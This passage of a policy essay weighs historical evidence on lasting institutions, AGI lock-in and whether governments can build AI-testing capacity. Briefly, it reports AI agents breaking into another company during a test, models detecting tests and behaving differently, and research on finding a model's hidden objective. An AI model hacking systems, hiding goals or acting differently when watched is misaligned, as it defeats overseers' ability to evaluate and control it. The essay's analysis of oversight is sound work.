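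It is also unclear how much of the prosperity cooperation caused, since richer villages can afford more clinics and clubs. Dell and colleagues accept that each may have reinforced the other. They expect habits of cooperation to last longest where few people move away and the central state is weak, conditions that fit rural Vietnam much better than California.

A broader concern about studies of long-run effects is that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a thousand villages provide much less information than a thousand unrelated observations. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), by the economist Morgan Kelly, examined 27 such studies and found that, in most of them, random patterns on a map often explained the outcome as well as the historical cause did. The Vietnamese result on consumption seems more reliable, because it stayed statistically significant when Dell and colleagues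 allowed for similarity between neighbours.

### Courts and police in the former Habsburg lands

The Habsburg Empire ruled much of central Europe until 1918. Historians generally consider its officials more honest than those of the neighboring Ottoman and Russian empires. *The empire is dead, long live the empire!* (Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people in former Habsburg territory still trust local officials more.

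The old Habsburg border runs through Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro, so within each country, people on both sides have shared a national government for generations. *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions* (Becker and Woessmann, 2013) summarises research that used a 2006 household survey to compare people living within 200 kilometres of each other on opposite sides of the border.

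People on the Habsburg side had more trust in the courts and police and were less likely to pay them bribes. In a separate survey, firms there also trusted the courts more. But people didn't trust one another more or join more civic organisations, and there was no significant difference in trust in presidents or parliaments. In Vietnam, the lasting difference was mainly in how neighbours worked together. Old states can apparently have quite different lasting effects, though both studies found them at the local level.

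When the researchers moved the border 100 kilometres in either direction, the effect disappeared, so it probably doesn't reflect a general difference between west and east. The two sides were also similar in altitude, the size of their medieval cities and their access to medieval trade routes.

The main doubt is how the trust survived. Wars and expulsions moved so many people that parents alone are unlikely to have passed it on. Becker and Woessmann suggest that everyday dealings within towns, schooling and the quality of local officials may also have mattered, but leave the question open. Without an answer, a government wanting the same result wouldn't know what to copy.

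The length of Habsburg rule made no clear difference either. Becker and Woessmann point out that some theories predict a lasting effect even from short exposure. A sceptic could reply that if good administration builds trust, longer exposure to it should build more. Places up to 200 kilometres apart can also differ in many ways that neighbouring villages don't.

Poland shows how easily institutions can get credit for differences that have other causes. Prussia, Austria and Russia once divided the country among them, and *Persistent Effects of Empires* finds that their former territories still vote differently. The formerly Prussian areas vote more for anti-communist parties than the formerly Russian ones do, largely because of infrastructure that Prussia built during industrialisation. The formerly Austrian areas give more support to religious conservatives, because Austria and Russia treated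 the Catholic Church so differently. They also give more support to liberals, partly as a legacy of Austria's decentralised, democratic government. Of these effects, only the support for liberals lends much support to the case for accountable institutions.

### Democracy, growth and disaster deaths

Studies of many countries can show whether institutions matter beyond a few borders, but it is harder to rule out other causes. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, studied what happened to GDP per person when countries became democratic. Countries often do so during an economic crisis, so an ordinary recovery afterwards could look like a benefit of democracy. The researchers therefore included each country's recent GDP in their equation:

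yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + country effect + year effect + ε

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person and D is 1 if the country is a democracy that year. Because a gain in one year raises GDP in later years too, the long-run effect is

β ÷ (1 − γ₁ − γ₂ − …)

They found that becoming a democracy raised GDP per person by about 20 percent in the long run, which they put at roughly 30 years (ProMarket, 2018). That is about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

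The long-run estimate is sensitive to how persistent the gains are. If democracy raises GDP by 0.8 percent in the first year, the long-run effect is about 16 percent when the γs add up to 0.95, 20 percent when they add up to 0.96, and 27 percent when they add up to 0.97. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results with two other methods. But *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that research on whether democracy causes growth has shown "at best weak results". A gain of 20 percent is also far too small to explain why democracies are so much richer than other countries. And a democracy can have a weak administration, so this evidence is more about accountability than state capacity.

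*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Matthew Kahn, 2005) examines an outcome closer to an AI emergency, comparing disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones, but fewer people died in them. Kahn estimates that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

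A plausible reason is that honest inspectors enforce building codes, and sound buildings protect people for decades. The main doubt is that institutional quality and income rise together, so it is hard to tell which saves lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt found more disaster deaths where constitutions gave the executive stronger emergency powers. If both findings are right, a government preparing for disasters should put more effort into its inspectors than into its emergency powers. However, weak administration might explain both patterns.

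### If AI makes institutions permanent

Dai Viet and the Habsburg Empire both ended, as did nearly every state that existed a thousand years ago. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They don't claim that anyone will or should build such an institution.

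Their argument depends on AGI removing the usual reasons that institutions change. The table sets each step beside an objection.

| Why institutions usually change | What AGI might make possible | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People forget or reinterpret the founders' aims | Digital storage of the aims, along with AI systems that understand them | A perfect record may still give no clear answer in a situation nobody foresaw |
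| Leaders die, and staff leave or rebel | AI staff that don't age and that share the institution's goals | Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system the goals they want |
| A disaster destroys the institution | Copies in many places | One shared flaw could corrupt every copy |
| Rivals defeat it | Overwhelming power, perhaps with the consent of most major states | Other states might fight to prevent it |

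Keeping many digital copies of an institution's founding rules protects them well against independent errors, but not against a failure that corrupts every copy at once. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in any year, and the institution repairs damaged copies every year by following the majority. With three copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once every 3,400 years, and with eleven, about once every 2.3 billion years. But if a single computer virus had a 0.1 percent chance each year of corrupting them all, the rules would last at most about a thousand years on average, however many copies there were.

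A more serious weakness is that the AI staff would need to have the right goals. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in July 2026, so today's developers couldn't build an AI that would reliably protect a constitution. Later developers might manage it, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are writing about much more advanced AI. If those developers failed, ordinary politics wouldn't necessarily return, because an AI system with goals nobody intended might be just as hard to remove.

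If lock-in is possible, the institutions that exist beforehand could affect what is locked in. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of lock-in, and stronger institutions would raise the chance that the result is an accountable government from 50 to 60 percent. They would then raise the overall chance of locking in an accountable government by only one percentage point, but the benefit could last for an extremely long time. This calculation assumes that the institutions would still have some influence when lock-in happens. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI might ignore them.

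Permanence would also be a poor goal for a good institution. Resilience includes the ability to change, and a permanent institution couldn't correct its founders' mistakes. If Dai Viet's rulers had been able to make their arrangements permanent, only men would vote for village councils today. A safer design would protect a few rules, such as regular elections, and allow everything else to change.

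### If AI compresses decades into years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make a different argument, which doesn't require anything to be permanent. They say AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine the past hundred years of inventions and crises happening in ten, which would have shortened the 13-day Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours.

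MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI will be able to do most of what human researchers do. The amount of research AI can do would then keep growing rapidly as companies build more chips and improve their software. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this amount is already growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do, though from a much lower base. They also assume that so much extra research would speed up technological progress even if new ideas get harder to find, and that governments wouldn't speed up to match.

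The most important objection is that thinking is only part of research. Cleverer designers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. If physical steps take up a tenth of the time needed to develop a technology and can't go any faster, a century of progress would still take ten years, even if AI did all the other work instantly. If they take up a third of the time, it would take 33 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast therefore requires AI to speed up experiments and construction too, perhaps with robots and better simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people and companies take years to adopt an invention.

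If the forecast is right, there is a stronger case for having institutions in place before the acceleration starts, and less reason to hope that they will improve with age. The benefits in the historical studies came slowly. If the 20 percent gain from democracy arrived at a steady rate over 30 years, a country would have only about 3 percent after five. Faster computers would not shorten the time it takes a generation to grow up, and the villages organised in 1698 had about 150 years to develop their habits before French rule.

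### Why the historical evidence supports the argument only partly

In Vietnam and the Habsburg lands, people's habits survived after the formal institutions disappeared. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead imagine a formal institution that survives because it no longer depends on people's habits. Evidence that villagers kept cooperating after their state had gone therefore doesn't support the claim that an AI system could keep a constitution in force. AI could even weaken habits of cooperation, because villagers learned them by having to share out taxes and maintain public works together, and communities might lose them if AI did this work.

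Published studies may also exaggerate how often past institutions have lasting effects. Researchers who find no difference across an old border may never write up the result, because it makes a less interesting paper than a sharp difference would. The literature may therefore omit hundreds of old borders that left no trace.

Even a perfect border study couldn't show whether institutions matter more than a central government's decisions. Comparing the two sides of a border cancels out whatever affects both equally, as central decisions usually do. In 1975 both sides of the old Dai Viet border came under communist rule, and the new government tried to collectivise the farms on both. Those decisions may have changed people's lives far more than anything that happened in 1698, but comparing the two sides can't measure their effect.

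## Can governments build capacity as fast as AI advances?

Dai Viet's villages had generations to form habits of cooperation, but a government that wants to test a new AI model before its release may have only a few weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024, the doubling time has been closer to four months.

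An agency has to finish its tests and rules before they are out of date, so its delay matters more than its size. It doesn't have to double its staff every four months, which no agency can do. How much a delay matters depends on the doubling time, as it does when harm spreads while officials deliberate.

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, an agency that needs six months to build a new test will face models that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the time it finishes. If it needs 18 months, because it must first get a law passed and hire people, the tasks will be about 23 times as long. Cutting the delay to two months would reduce the increase to 1.4 times. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, since a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful.

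Testing also gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because researchers pay people to do the same tasks for comparison. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and three experts attempt each one at $100 an hour. The comparison costs $30,000 if each task takes an hour and $1.2 million if each takes forty hours.

### Staff, money and legal powers

That would be 12 percent of the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart gets. Congress set aside the same amount in 2024. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year with equipment and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 specialists.

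The centre belongs to the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its name now abbreviates to CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent institute has run it since.

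The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Both might well happen, but a larger budget would be of limited use to anyone outside the White House if the results stayed secret.

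Congress could make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote.

The UK's AI Security Institute has done better. The government launched it in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier AI developer. The institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. But the UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a company can refuse or provide access only a few days before launch.

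The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which the office is part of, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which can give officials a warning before release. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the Act.

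| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | $10 million a year | About 125 staff in 2025, for many tasks |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access, mainly once a model is on the EU market |
| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | Can require restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
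| **Latest change** | Turned its focus to security in 2025 | Lost two directors and stopped publishing in 2026 | Gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |

The EU therefore has strong powers but few staff to use them. The UK is well staffed but lacks such powers. Most frontier developers are in the United States, whose own centre has few staff and little power.

### What the United States has set up since June

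President Trump's order of 2 June gave part of the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The process has four steps:

1. Officials develop a secret benchmark of how good a model is at cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
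2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can repair weaknesses first.

The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes them as the days before a broader release. But Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describe them as the days before the release to trusted partners, which would give officials earlier access.

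Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

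The advantage of a secret benchmark is that developers can't train a model to pass it. But this one measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing a virus. The Commerce Department's centre has its own voluntary agreements with developers, which also cover biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That leaves the weaker of the two testing bodies responsible for biological and chemical risks.

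The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September relies on the companies themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of control: safeguards that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these commitments into law. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims.

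CNA reports that at the December meeting the companies agreed to hire auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore have no agreed minimum to audit against for up to a month. As of November, the administration hadn't said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) says it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* says the report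 will also consider what responsibility the federal government should have for AI.

The Force's charter suggests a modest effort to build capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, it treats industry as the main vehicle for managing risk. The Force will review how the government learns of AI incidents and recommend improvements, but only under agencies' existing powers. Its work can continue beyond 120 days or pass to a permanent agency. Its leaders all have other demanding jobs. One of them, Scott Kupor, runs the office that oversees federal hiring, so he could do more than most officials to help an agency recruit testers. Another, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, so the company may hesitate to tell him about its problems.

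The Justice Department has since set up a task force of its own. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate investigations, recommend priorities for prosecutors and act as the department's contact with the Force. That may help the government punish criminals who misuse AI, but it doesn't add staff who can test AI models.

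The United States has created several bodies in six months, which is fast, but they mostly coordinate existing government staff or rely on people who work for the companies.

### Private auditors instead of public staff

A government short of testers can approve private ones. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out a general design for this. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI. In outline:

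1. The government decides what results it wants and licenses private bodies that can check for them.
2. Each developer has to hire one of these bodies and give it access to models, records and staff.
3. The body tests whether the developer meets the standard and requires changes if it doesn't.
4. The government rechecks some of the work, and withdraws the licence of a body that does it badly.

Two states have adopted parts of this. Illinois requires safety audits, and laws that California's governor signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires developers to produce much of what an auditor would examine. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety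 framework. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could lawfully report that none did, a gap that compulsory audits would fill.

An audit against SB 53 would still have a weakness, because each developer writes its own framework and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The law also has a high threshold for reporting incidents. If a model broke into another company's computers but injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The public sees only anonymous yearly totals of the reports the state receives.

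In this design the developer pays the auditor, as companies pay for financial audits. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent.

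The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, we can't tell which mattered most. Repeating a test of an AI model may also take weeks, whereas a second engineer can measure a chimney again quite cheaply.

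Credit ratings give similar evidence. In the early 1970s Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Moody's gave higher ratings during this period. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Competition between raters didn't solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency gained customers, the two older ones gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. AI developers could shop around in the same way. If each of five auditors has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and a developer can try them in secret until one says yes, the chance that it gets a pass is

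1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

With one assigned auditor, it stays at 20 percent. The suggestion in California's November report that officials could assign auditors is therefore more important than it may look. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they start would also help.

Rechecking a sample of private audits takes far fewer public staff than doing every audit. Suppose an auditor does ten audits a year and fakes three. If officials repeat two of the ten, chosen at random, they have a 53 percent chance of catching at least one fake. That is probably enough to deter an auditor that would lose its licence if caught. But the state still needs a few people as skilled as the auditors, so private auditing reduces the shortage of skilled officials without ending it.

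### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An auditor who visits only before each release will miss much of what happens between visits. Under SB 53, developers send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the laboratory but is employed by someone else, could watch training and internal use every day. They might have noticed an attack by a company's own agents well before the company traced it.

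Regulators have embedded inspectors in nuclear plants and banks for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. These inspectors don't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that, over several years, acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid while resident inspectors were on site.

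Bank supervisors have found it harder to stay independent. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Changing the inspector can reveal this kind of leniency. State and federal supervisors take turns examining some American banks, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

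An AI laboratory could put similar pressure on an evaluator, who might hope to work there later for several times the pay. Rotating evaluators would reduce the risk, as would banning them from joining the company for a year or two afterwards, though a strict ban would make them harder to recruit. Evaluators would also need a way to warn officials without the company's permission.

### Citizens' assemblies

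Some decisions about AI don't need technical staff. An expert can estimate how often a shutdown rule would produce false alarms, but not how many the public should tolerate. A citizens' assembly could advise on that. Its members are ordinary people chosen at random, usually with quotas for age, sex and region, who hear from experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, which are smaller versions of citizens' assemblies, with 36 people in total. Each jury met for five days and considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, most jurors preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight.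 This distinction is sensible, and a regulator could use it. But 36 people are too few to represent a country, and a third jury might have disagreed.

In a larger exercise, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Participants voted online without a long discussion, so the study is weaker evidence about assemblies than about public input in general.

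Assemblies take months to organise, so they can't keep up with each new model. They are better suited to setting a standard that lasts several years, such as the level of evidence officials need before suspending a service. A government would then not have to debate that standard during an emergency.

### Whether AI can do the government's work

AI could itself help governments keep up with its advances if it makes officials much more productive. Justin Bullock, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that advanced AI might radically improve state capacity, with better services and more responsive bureaucracies. He also warns that nobody may be answerable for decisions that officials leave to algorithms.

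Early trials in government have had mixed results. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. For an institute with 100 testers, that would be like hiring six more. But people are poor judges of how much time they save. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial with 1,000 licences and found no evidence that Copilot had raised productivity. Users wrote emails and summaries faster, but their data analysis was slower and worse.

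Those trials used models that are now two years old, and current ones would surely do better. The larger obstacle may be how offices are organised. Xavier cites research finding that governments benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, structures and culture. A better model wouldn't have solved this problem at the tax department, which received accurate fraud warnings but followed them up late.

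An agency that tests AI may gain more from using AI than most agencies. Much of its work is writing software and reading long records of what a model did, and AI is good at both. But the agency would be relying on the technology it is supposed to check. It should at least test each model with one from a different developer and have people recheck a random sample of the results.

Testing may also need to expand just to stay as reliable as it is now. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees. The US regulator of medical devices had authorised more than 1,250 products with AI by early 2025, and most are narrow tools whose performance reviewers can still assess. But some recent frontier models can detect testing and behave differently during it. Rost rated six systems of oversight and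 found the problem most serious where the AI was most capable. He made all the ratings himself and says that six cases can't show whether capable AI caused the weakness or the oversight was badly designed.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of ordinary tasks. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once needs about 150 trials. If the model recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves well in them, the rate in tests falls to 0.1 percent, and the tester needs about 3,000 trials. If the model recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, no number of trials would reveal the behaviour.

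Better access to a model can matter more than running additional trials. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, the only team without access to the model's weights and training data, failed. An experiment with four teams is far from proof, but it suggests that the EU's power to demand internal information might be more useful than a large increase in staff.

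### How to tell whether the gap is closing

Budgets and staff numbers are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of whether an agency can find a dangerous flaw. Pandemic preparedness scores measured things governments had bought or written down, and they poorly predicted how many people became infected. Better measurements would record what an agency managed to do.

| Measurement | Sign that the gap is closing |
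|---|---|
| Share of leading models that government testers examine before release, and for how many days | Nearly all of them, with time to finish the tests |
| Months from the first sign of a new dangerous ability to a working test for it | Fewer months than AI's doubling time |
| Share of deliberately hidden flaws that testers find | Steady or rising as models improve |
| Share of private audits that a random recheck overturns | Falling, while officials recheck as many as before |
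| Vacancies and length of service among technical staff | Fewer vacancies, and people who stay for several generations of models |

The share of hidden flaws that testers find is the most informative measure, because whoever planted the flaws knows which models have them. Every six months, an outside group could train a dangerous behaviour into some models, leave others unaltered, and give them all to the agency to test. If testers found 80 percent of the flaws one year and 50 percent the next, the agency would be falling behind even if its budget had doubled. The group would have to use recent models each time, since an agency could get better at testing old models without keeping up with new ones.

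Officials could publish most of these figures without revealing how the tests work. The Super Intelligence Force's February report could include how many models the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre have examined and how long each test took. A low number would be embarrassing, but it would give Congress a much better idea of what another $10 million would buy.
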